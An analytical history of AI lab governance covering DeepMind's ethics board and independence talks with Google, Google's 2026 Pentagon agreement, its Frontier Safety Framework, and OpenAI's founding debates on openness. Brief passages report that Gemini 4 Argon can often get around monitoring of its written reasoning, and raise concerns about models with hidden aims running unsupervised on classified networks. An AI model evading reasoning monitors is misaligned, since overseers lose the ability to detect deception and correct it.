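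Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it, supposedly to keep it safe for humanity. *Book review* says that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and that accounts conflict on whether Google or Musk offered DeepMind more independence. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million.

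Nobody has published the contract, so its terms are known only from what people have said about it. The evidence for the ban on military use is fairly good. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in early 2015 that the terms of the sale ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. When an interviewer asked him about the military promise ten years later, he defended the change of policy and did not deny that the promise had existed. He also confirmed the ethics board in 2015, but the companies never named its members.

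The evidence is weakest for the most far-reaching term, which reportedly gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. Hodson reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the transaction, that the term was in an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that senior London barristers drew up and DeepMind and Google signed in the year before the sale. Another unnamed source, close to both companies, told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

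If Hodson's sources were right, the founders had obtained an unusual concession for an acquisition. Google would have owned DeepMind but could not have taken its most important product on its own authority. This addressed the fear that one giant company would rule through AGI. It did less to check the founders, who would have judged their own work.

The agreement also depended on someone being able to tell when DeepMind had created AGI. No agreed test exists, and companies have a commercial reason to dispute whether a system qualifies. A model that fell short of AGI could still help design a weapon, but the board's control, as Hodson describes it, would not have covered such a model. Hassabis and Suleyman negotiated for stronger oversight for years after the sale but did not get it.

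### The weapons promise after the sale

DeepMind and Google agreed to the ban on military use while DeepMind was still an independent company. Once Google owned DeepMind in 2014, no outside party had an obvious interest in enforcing the ban. Google later made a broader public commitment, which also proved easy to withdraw.

That commitment came in 2018, after employees protested against Google's work for the Pentagon on analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. Google then dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of the principles. In the same year, DeepMind and all three of its founders signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development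 or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. In the interview about the 2014 promise, he said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win, so Google needed to work with governments. He maintained that the principles had not really changed, because Google had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

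It is hard to accept that nothing had changed, because a rule about weighing benefits lets a company decide after it has been offered money, when a ban would already have committed it to refuse. Hassabis made a serious argument to Mallaby for weighing benefits, which is that people who draw bright lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. But the 2014 promise and the 2018 principles were both bright lines drawn in advance, and Google removed the public one, from 2018, when military work had become more attractive.

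The dispute escalated in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up contractual limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and accept "all lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. About 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition asking Dean to stop any similar deal at Google. Dean joined other AI specialists in a court brief supporting Anthropic, though Google filed none. In April more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified AI work.

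Google signed a classified agreement that month. According to press reports, it lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires the company to help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request.

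Google's managers told staff that supplying its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. They could also point to Google's withdrawal in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw, but Google's official reason was a lack of resources.

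Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned over the agreement. He had written a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force and barred AI profiling of people not already under investigation. He sent it to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff, and by Turner's account they never assessed it. Turner argues that the wording "should not" isn't binding. He also points out that Google cannot weigh benefits against harms, as Hassabis says it must, if it does not know what the Pentagon does with its models.

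His other objection is about loss of control. Developers look for deception partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Turner believes the Pentagon will run Google's models on isolated classified networks, where Google's engineers cannot read that reasoning and there may be no trained military staff to read it instead. A model with hidden aims would then be working close to weapons and commanders with less supervision than it has in an office. Google has not described the technical arrangement, so he is guessing, but classified systems are normally cut off from outside networks.

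The Pentagon would still have had AI if Google had refused. Pentagon officials say OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and several other companies have accepted similar terms, and Turner concedes that Musk's xAI would have supplied its models whatever Google did. He thinks an early refusal by Google might have encouraged OpenAI to hold out alongside Anthropic. Nobody can test that now, but Google had far more money than Anthropic to withstand the government's anger.

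Turner knew of only one other person who left over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said management had "lost its moral compass". Hassabis, Legg and Dean stayed. A signatory of the 2018 pledge could argue that selling a model without a binding ban on autonomous weapons is different from supporting such weapons. Turner rejects this because Google knew the Pentagon wanted them when Google gave up the power to refuse.

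## DeepMind's failed attempt at independent oversight (2015–2021)

When Google bought DeepMind, it promised the founders an ethics board. The board's only known meeting was in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, with Musk as host. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Hassabis, Google co-founder Larry Page, Google chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended.

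DeepMind's founders wanted a body that could hold Google to the terms of the sale, which reportedly gave the board control of AGI if DeepMind built it. To do that, the body needed a fixed membership, a list of things it could forbid and a way to enforce its decisions against Google. The accounts of the meeting describe a discussion but no decisions. DeepMind presented its plans, and the guests disagreed about how much there was to fear. According to a 2023 New York Times account, Suleyman warned that people who lost their jobs to AI would turn on the industry, but Schmidt and Page thought he was exaggerating.

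Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless, because Google's leaders would never accept a limit on their own power. Four months later Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI. Hassabis was furious. Mallaby writes, in a passage of his biography quoted in *Book review*, that the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans as invited guests and then used what they heard "to double-cross him". Each side had a reason to blame the other, since Musk had tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and Hassabis had lost his hope of a single careful project.

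The board did not meet again. DeepMind had invited people who understood AI, were rich and had no obligations to Google, which also made them well placed to start a competitor.

A former employee told a reporter in 2021 that the ethics board had never existed or convened. The gathering at SpaceX may have been an informal council, while the board described in the sale agreement existed only on paper. In that case, the former employee's claim does not contradict the other accounts, and Hodson's source, who said that all three founders sat on the board, may have been describing the one in the agreement.

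### Project Mario

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become one of several companies owned by a new parent, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders could now hope to stay in the group without answering to Google's managers. According to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), they next designed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. They called it Project Mario, a code name that Business Insider had already reported in 2021.

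If such a board decided by simple majority, each company would have needed at least two of the three independent members to reach five votes, even if its own three voted together. Neither Alphabet, as the laboratory's owner, nor DeepMind's scientists, as AGI's builders, could have decided alone whether to use it. Hassabis's earlier idea of a secluded research centre had left that decision to the scientists, so Project Mario was a better answer to the fear that a few people would rule through AGI.

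The board's independence would have depended largely on who chose the independent members and who could dismiss them. If Alphabet could replace them, it would effectively have had six votes. As under the 2014 agreement, somebody would have had to recognise AGI, and the board would have relied on DeepMind's researchers, who might have had reasons to delay. Alphabet would still have owned the company and could have cut its budget, reassigned staff or withheld computers without asking the board.

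### The global interest company

The founders then tried to change who owned DeepMind. They wanted it to become a "global interest company", their own name for a business that would serve the whole world. The law has no such category, so they planned to use a British form called a company limited by guarantee, which is common among charities and clubs. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. The members promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails, and they usually choose the directors. British law also lets a company adopt purposes other than enriching its members, which the directors must then pursue.

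The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had sought a structure used by non-profits because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were researching. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the passage. Other press reports from that year say DeepMind's leaders told staff about the plan at a retreat in Scotland in 2017. Alphabet was to keep paying for the research and receive an exclusive licence to the results, on condition that it did not use them for weapons or surveillance. A board of Google executives, DeepMind executives and outsiders would review the work. One person who had seen a shortlist of outsiders said Barack Obama was on it.

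Under this design, Alphabet would have gone from owning DeepMind to being its main customer. The directors would have made the final decisions about AGI, and no shareholder could have voted them out. That independence was also a danger, because if the directors of such a company are its only members, they choose their own successors, and nobody outside can remove them without going to court or changing the law. The licence was a second weakness, because if it covered AGI, Alphabet would still have got most of the practical power, limited only by the ban on weapons and surveillance. If it excluded AGI, Alphabet would have paid for years of research without a right to the result it most wanted.

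### The plan to leave

DeepMind's founders also planned to leave Google and fund a new lab with outside money. Mallaby reports that they obtained pledges of $5 billion, including $1 billion from Hoffman. Hassabis had felt betrayed by Hoffman in 2015 but was evidently willing to put that aside.

This plan would have given Alphabet no vote on AGI. The founders could have written the new lab's rules themselves, subject to their backers' demands. Even a sympathetic backer like Hoffman might have had divided loyalties, because he had been on the board of Microsoft, one of Google's largest rivals, since 2017.

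The $5 billion had only been promised. DeepMind spent a little over £700 million (about $900 million) in 2019, according to its British accounts. At that rate the money would have lasted only five to six years, even if spending had not grown. The new lab would also have had to buy the computing power that had persuaded Hassabis to choose Google.

The founders could not have taken the old lab with them either, because Google owned the company, its code and its patents. In Britain, inventions that researchers make in their normal work usually belong to their employer. Researchers could resign, but notice periods and non-compete clauses could have delayed them for months, and they would have had to rebuild their tools from memory without copying Google's property. The threat to leave still gave the founders some leverage, because the lab would have been worth much less to Google without its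 researchers. The New York Times reported that Google responded to the founders' 2017 attempt to break away by raising pay and share awards for them and their staff, and the founders stayed.

### The 2018 term sheet

According to Mallaby, the two sides had a term sheet in 2018 under which DeepMind would receive $15 billion over ten years. A term sheet outlines a deal and is usually not binding. DeepMind would have gained independence and kept Google's funding. If the final contract had followed the global interest company model, the company's directors would have controlled AGI, and Alphabet would have had its licence and any board seats it kept.

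The sum came to $1.5 billion a year, about two-thirds more than DeepMind spent in 2019. That was generous at the time, but the cost of training leading models rose so fast that a budget fixed in 2018 would probably have run short well before 2028. DeepMind would then have needed more money from Google or another investor, who could have asked for some control in return.

The $5 billion and $15 billion figures come from Mallaby's book. He spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis and also interviewed others, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. This makes him a very good source on what DeepMind's side wanted, but a less certain source on how firmly Google had agreed. Google may have seen the term sheet as one more proposal while Hassabis thought it was nearly a deal.

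### How the talks ended

In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to win more autonomy was over. He said an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Singh (2021) writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that Alphabet called off the talks, and that the options DeepMind's leaders had proposed included a partial spin-out.

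Singh and Slashdot are not independent sources, because both relied on the Journal's report, which quoted unnamed people. But that report appeared nearly five years before Mallaby's book and matches its account of the long negotiation, the non-profit structure and the outcome. It is therefore fairly safe to believe that DeepMind asked for legal independence and Google refused, though the exact terms are less certain.

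The founders had proposed a board on which neither company had a majority. Google's executives instead had a majority on the actual board, where they would judge the work of a lab that Google owned.

### Why Google kept control

Google had good commercial reasons to refuse. It had bought DeepMind and then covered its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019 alone. That year Alphabet also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. After spending so much, almost any owner would hesitate to hand the company to directors it could not replace. AI was also becoming part of Google's main products. An exclusive licence would have protected some of this value, but Google could have ended up in a dispute over what the licence covered. It would also have depended on people who might one day decide that its most valuable use of AI was unethical.

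Commercial interest does not fully explain why the attempt failed. Google's leaders already thought AI was central to the business when the two sides drew up the term sheet in 2018, and they would have had little reason to get that far if profit alone had ruled out independence. One possible explanation is that Google had more and more to lose by giving up control. *Book review* describes serious tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Pichai, who seemed slow to see how much AI might do and so may have been less concerned about who controlled it. By 2021, language models had shown that larger systems would bring commercial gains. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that Google wanted to "significantly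 accelerate" its progress. If DeepMind had become independent in 2018, it could have refused the merger.

DeepMind's founders could not impose independent oversight because they had sold the company. They could only ask for it or threaten to resign. But leaving was still possible. Researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, without their old employer's code, and raised enough money to compete. *Book review* makes a similar point about DeepMind's original sale, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic later proved it possible, though hard, to fund a leading lab without selling it. But leaving would have required Hassabis, who disliked raising money, to raise far more than he had before the sale.

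Google could also object to the independent directors. Directors with no money at stake would lose nothing by blocking a useful system, but giving them a financial stake would end their independence. They might be too cautious, follow public opinion or enjoy the importance of the post. They would also depend on DeepMind's staff to explain the technology, and so might end up voting with DeepMind. Such people are also hard to choose. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later after employees protested against one of the members. Choosing three people to hold the deciding votes on AGI would have been much harder than choosing that council, which could only give advice.

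This objection is a reason to design the board carefully, for example with fixed terms, its own technical staff and a narrow list of decisions. It only weakly supports leaving the decision to Google's executives, because they have incentives too. When their pay depends on the share price, they gain from a quick release but bear only a tiny part of the harm if it goes wrong.

Google could fairly object that a private group of nine people chosen by two companies has no obvious right to decide for humanity what happens to AGI. Google is at least answerable to somebody, since its shareholders can sue, regulators can fine it, and Alphabet must publish its accounts. But Alphabet is not very answerable to its shareholders, because Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold special shares that give them just over half the votes.

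Personal quarrels explain why the first board failed better than they explain why the last talks failed. Musk had fallen out with Hassabis over the sale and with Page over whether it mattered if machines replaced people. He would have been a difficult board member under any rules. After that, departures mattered more. Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for an ethics board, went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019 and moved to a job at Google that December. In the same month, Page and Brin gave up their executive posts, and Pichai became head of Alphabet as well as Google. The people who had made the promises of 2014 no longer ran the company responsible for keeping them. A contract with an independent trustee could have survived these changes in a way that goodwill between founders could not.

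The best explanation for the failure is that Google legally owned DeepMind and had a growing commercial interest. DeepMind asked Google to give up control and offered only its staff's continued loyalty in return, but Google found that it could keep most of them by paying them more.

### Who governs DeepMind's models in 2026

Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu now oversees Google's Gemini development and frontier research, while Hassabis advises, according to Pichai's memo to staff, reported in The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

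Hassabis, the founder who had negotiated for DeepMind's independence, no longer runs the lab. He told employees that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to influence what happened next. Axios also noted that Google's next large model was months late and that many DeepMind employees had been protesting. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, describes two competing explanations for Hassabis's decision and a shift of authority from London to California.

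Inside the company, the Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a body above it, the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. The council discusses the risks of AGI and how to spread its benefits, which are close to the subjects DeepMind wanted its own board to decide. But it only makes recommendations to Google's managers and Alphabet's board. Directors from outside the company may sit on it, but they owe their duties to Alphabet.

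The forum works under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a policy first published in 2024 and last revised in April 2026. It sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires safeguards. These thresholds cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and the automation of AI research, which the framework treats together with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. The April revision added lower thresholds in some areas to catch significant risks earlier. Google tests each new frontier model before its first outside release, and sets alarms below the main thresholds to allow time to prepare. If a model crosses a main threshold, staff must write a safety case arguing that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A corporate governance body must approve the case before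 general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas.

The framework is more detailed than anything reported about the old ethics board and, unlike the 2014 agreement, it applies to models that fall well short of AGI. But Google decides how much risk is acceptable. It may take into account what other companies have released, on the reasoning that one more dangerous model adds little danger if similar ones are already available with few safeguards. That can be true of any single release, but if every lab reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. For the misuse thresholds, the framework requires safeguards against harmful use only when Google releases a model outside the company. None of its risk areas covers Google itself using AGI to dominate others, the danger DeepMind's founders had wanted an independent board to prevent.

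*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revised framework, welcomes the lower thresholds but calls the new governance section thin. It objects that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the first big test of the revised framework. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity specialists, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. They received it without the usual restrictions on cyber work, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections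 on tests by independent outsiders.

The 217-page safety report gives critics far more to examine than DeepMind published in its early years. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several of the thresholds. He also found that Argon can often get around monitoring of its written reasoning, though it then does worse on hard tasks. He complained that many scores lacked enough explanation to be understood. Outsiders could therefore identify problems, but Google still decided whether to release the model.

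In late August, a month before the announcement, Digitimes' *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 responsible AI staff would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs department in early September, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and become less able to find dangers in new models.

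## OpenAI's founding: keeping AGI out of one company's hands (2015–2016)

At the start of 2015 Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, which gives start-ups early funding and advice, and wrote about AI as a worried outsider. By December he had gone from asking governments to regulate the technology to founding a lab to build it. His posts and emails from that year record most of the steps.

### Altman's two posts

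In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (February 2015), Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought some other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills, but he expected a virus to leave survivors, which a machine might not. In 2011, Legg had also ranked machine intelligence as a greater danger than an engineered virus.

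Altman thought the machine would harm people in pursuit of some other goal, not out of hatred. He argued, much as Omohundro had, that almost any goal could make use of resources people need, and he compared the result to people washing bacteria off their hands. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He would not guess when such a machine might arrive. He thought progress might look slow and then speed up sharply once software began to improve itself, or might be so gradual that people barely noticed.

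Altman's second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, came out in the first week of March 2015, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported on it that week. In the post, Altman asked the United States and every other government to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He wanted the rules to address both malicious people using AI to wreck financial markets or air traffic control and developers building a superhuman system that behaves unpredictably.

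Regulators would search worldwide for groups that seemed to be training an advanced AI or getting help from one, and companies would regularly show them what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers would have to work on computers cut off from any network, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman system would have built-in rules requiring it not to harm humanity, to detect other such systems but do nothing about them, and otherwise to have no effect on the world. Governments would also fund research, especially on safety, by groups that complied.

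Altman doubted that the development safeguards would prevent anything but accidental errors, and he admitted that nobody knew how to build the rules into a machine. The last rule, that the system have no effect on the world, could at best have been a temporary measure, because such a system would be of little use to its owner. He especially thanked Dario Amodei for reading drafts. Holden Karnofsky also read them, as did Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI.

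Neither post warns that one company might rule through AI. Altman raised that danger in another essay from early 2015, which the forum post *YC President Sam Altman The Software Revolution* quotes. He suggested there that people might be able to build a good AI to stop a bad one. The forum post calls this inadequate, but the idea became OpenAI's main argument for spreading AI widely.

### From regulation to a rival lab

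On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

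In the email, Altman moves quickly from arguing that nobody can stop AI to proposing to build it. He does not consider whether governments could slow the work down, although he had argued in March that some regulation would not make American companies lose their lead. He promised that the lab would support all regulation. But in June he advised Musk that a planned public letter on the subject should wait until the lab was under way, and the letter isn't known to have been published afterwards.

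Altman also gave no reason why it would be bad for Google to win, but Musk had two. One was that his friend Larry Page, according to Musk, wanted a digital superintelligence and called him a "specieist" for putting humans first. This quarrel is known only from later recollections, which disagree about the date. The New York Times placed it at a July 2015 party for Musk's birthday, which would be after Altman's email, while Isaacson's biography places it in 2013.

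Musk's other reason was DeepMind, and the evidence for this one dates from the time. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". A Vanity Fair article, excerpted in pbokelly's *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017), reported that Musk would rather reach superhuman AI first and give it to the world than leave it to an elite, even one made up of friends like Page.

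These emails support what Altman told the court in 2026, that OpenAI began partly because no one person should control AGI. In June 2015 he described the lab's mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, because it seemed safest for many people to have the technology.

Musk's fear of DeepMind was somewhat unfair to its founders. They were also trying to stop Google from controlling AGI alone, and Musk knew this because he had hosted their ethics board.

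### The safeguards Altman proposed

A lab that meant to build the first AGI also needed a way to stop its own leaders from misusing the technology. In June 2015 Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Researchers' rewards would not depend on what they built, so they would gain nothing by releasing a dangerous system. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

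In October Altman suggested a Safety Board, which he called the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. The phrase recalls missile launches, which require two officers to each turn a key. But Altman proposed himself and Musk as the board's first two members, with up to three more joining over the following year. The two men were also going to run the lab, so the board would have started with no members independent of the lab's leadership.

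By 20 November Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would forbid releasing any technology that might compromise humanity's safety unless the board consented, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The directors would be Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. In his reply, Musk objected that the lab looked like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and said an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably work better. He did not mention the safety clause. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange during its dispute with Musk.

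Researchers would be the first to know that a system was dangerous, and the duty written into their contracts would have given them grounds to refuse an order to release it.

OpenAI attached its certificate of incorporation and first bylaws to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's attorney general, so anyone can compare the proposals with what the founders signed.

| Safeguard | Proposed | Outcome |
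|---|---|---|
| Five people to decide how to use the technology | June 2015 | The group never formed |
| Safety Board as a "second key" | October 2015 | Absent from the certificate and the bylaws |
| Board consent for dangerous releases | November 2015 | Absent from the bylaws |
| Reference to the consent rule in researchers' contracts | November 2015 | Not publicly known |
| Non-profit status | May 2015 | In the certificate of 8 December 2015 |

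The 2015 certificate gives the lab's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It states that the technology will benefit the public and that the lab will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It does not mention safety or AGI. The Verge attributes to the certificate a promise to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", but those words are not in the filed document and probably come from a later version.

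The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, put all the lab's powers under the direction of its board. The directors could therefore have forbidden a dangerous release if they heard about it in time. Altman's clause would have gone further by requiring their consent, so a release they hadn't been told about would have broken the lab's own rules. Even that protection would have been weak, because the directors were also the organisation's only members, who elected the board and could change the bylaws.

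The registration form, which California received in August 2017, lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, the lab's chief operating officer. Any two of them could have carried a decision. The form may have been out of date, because the funder Open Philanthropy had announced that March that Karnofsky would join the board. But for more than a year after the launch, OpenAI appears to have had none of the outside directors Altman had described.

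That left non-profit status as the only safeguard known to have been in force. It dedicated the lab's property to its charitable purpose and barred anyone from taking the profits. But it did not prevent a small group from controlling AGI, since a non-profit's directors can be as powerful as a company's.

OpenAI's releases became subject to something like a second approval in 2025, when it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety. The agreement also names a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced at the same time. The committee's members come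 from the non-profit's board, so the power to halt a release remains inside OpenAI.

### The argument for spreading AI widely

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges. Conn (2015) copied the announcement that day for the Future of Life Institute, in *OpenAI Announced*. In that copy, the founders wrote that they believed AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On the lab's website, the phrase now ends at "as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). Someone has apparently removed "safely", which was the announcement's only limit on distribution.

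Altman and Musk explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Levy asked whether they would be arming a villain, whom he called Dr Evil. Altman answered that society keeps bad people in check because most people are good and act together. He thought that if many people had AIs of about the same strength, the good ones should likewise be able to stop the occasional bad one. But if one AI were vastly stronger than the rest, he said, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr Evil got hold of it. Musk agreed that having many AIs was probably better than having a few.

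This argument holds only if the AIs stay roughly equal and defence is about as easy as attack. The second condition is reasonable for fraud or hacking, since defenders can repair their software, but much less so for the engineered virus that Altman had written about in February. A lone attacker has to succeed only once, and the well-meaning majority's AIs help only if they detect the outbreak and produce a vaccine in time.

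### Alexander's and Bostrom's objections

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, published his objection to OpenAI six days after its launch. He imagined people in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, so they sent every household instructions for building one from car parts. Anyone who assembled the bomb wrongly would destroy a hemisphere.

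Alexander thought the founders should worry less about who would control the first superintelligence than about whether anyone could. He would count it as a victory if anybody could control it, even Dr Evil. He asked readers to imagine a race between Dr Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr Amoral is faster, so Dr Good can win only if he has better researchers or better ideas. If Dr Good publishes his ideas, Dr Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download them and switch on an AI while Dr Good is still testing.

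He also disputed that a monopoly was so dangerous. If AI improved slowly, he argued, a government would notice a company becoming too powerful and could regulate it or break it up. A company could escape this only if its AI went from being weak to being stronger than the American military before anyone could respond. But then many equal AIs would not have time to develop and restrain one another, so openness would not provide the defence Altman expected.

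This is a strong argument, but Alexander relied on governments to act, and a government may want the monopoly for itself. He also treated a takeover by Google rather lightly, asking whether Page would be a worse ruler than the ones people already had. And he assumed that Dr Amoral would have a supercomputer. The strongest systems now need data centres that very few organisations can afford, so a published method is less dangerous than he feared. It is also less useful to ordinary people than Altman hoped, because they cannot afford to run the strongest AI.

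Nick Bostrom was more divided about openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected it to do mostly good in the short term, and he favoured openness about safety methods and a lab's goals at any stage. But he worried that sharing code and scientific results would tighten the race between competitors just as advanced AI arrived, so that no lab could adopt a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind.

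*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an earlier paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains a simple model of this. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals the care it took. Suppose the leading team's skill exceeds its only rival's by 0.3. If the rival takes no care, the leader can take care up to 0.3 and still finish first, so the chance of a safe AI is at most 30%. If the leader publishes everything and the two teams become equally skilled, the leader can't take any care without losing to a rival that takes none.

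The model leaves out, among other things, that care sometimes makes a product better and that customers and regulators may punish a careless lab. It also assumes that the winner's purposes don't matter, although OpenAI was founded out of fear of what a particular winner would do.

### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his OpenAI co-founders a message that linked to Alexander's essay and complained that they were promoting open-source AI as a cure-all when it was "actually very dangerous". The version first made public hid the sender's name, but The Verge identifies him as Demis Hassabis. Hassabis had a commercial interest in discouraging a rival to DeepMind, but people with no stake in the company had already made the same argument.

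Sutskever answered within an hour. He agreed that if AI takes off suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, as in the case Alexander described, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he added, sharing was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

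Three weeks earlier Altman had told Levy, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Researchers who joined because of that promise did not know that OpenAI's research director expected to break it. But the founders were not hiding the idea completely. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a *Wired* fact-checker saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, though he did not mention recruitment. Musk's "Yup" makes it hard for him to argue that OpenAI betrayed him simply by publishing less.

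Sutskever's position was safer than Altman's, but it gave up most of the original defence against a monopoly. Altman had wanted many people to have AIs so that they could restrain one another, whereas Sutskever proposed that one lab should keep the AI and share what it produced. By the time OpenAI had 60 staff, probably in 2017, it had adopted Sutskever's position and promised on its mission page to spread AGI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. A lab that shares the benefits still decides who gets them and what the AI does, so the public has to trust the people in charge. OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect two days after Sutskever's email, did not include the clause that would have limited those people.

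### The special projects of July 2016

In July 2016 Sutskever, Amodei and Altman published a list of four projects, called *Special projects*, on OpenAI's blog and invited experts to lead them. Two of the projects were about the founders' fears.

The first was to detect whether anyone was secretly using a breakthrough AI. The reasoning was that as more organisations spent more on AI, the chance grew that one would make a major advance, conceal it and use it maliciously. The suggested places to look for signs were the news, financial markets and online games. For instance, a secret AI that traded shares or played poker for money might win more consistently than any person could.

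Altman had said in March 2015 that governments should do this job, and now his own lab was offering to do it. The method would work only against an owner who used the AI in public and was greedy enough to be noticed. Someone using the AI to design a weapon or speed up further AI research would leave little trace in a market. OpenAI isn't known to have published any results from the project.

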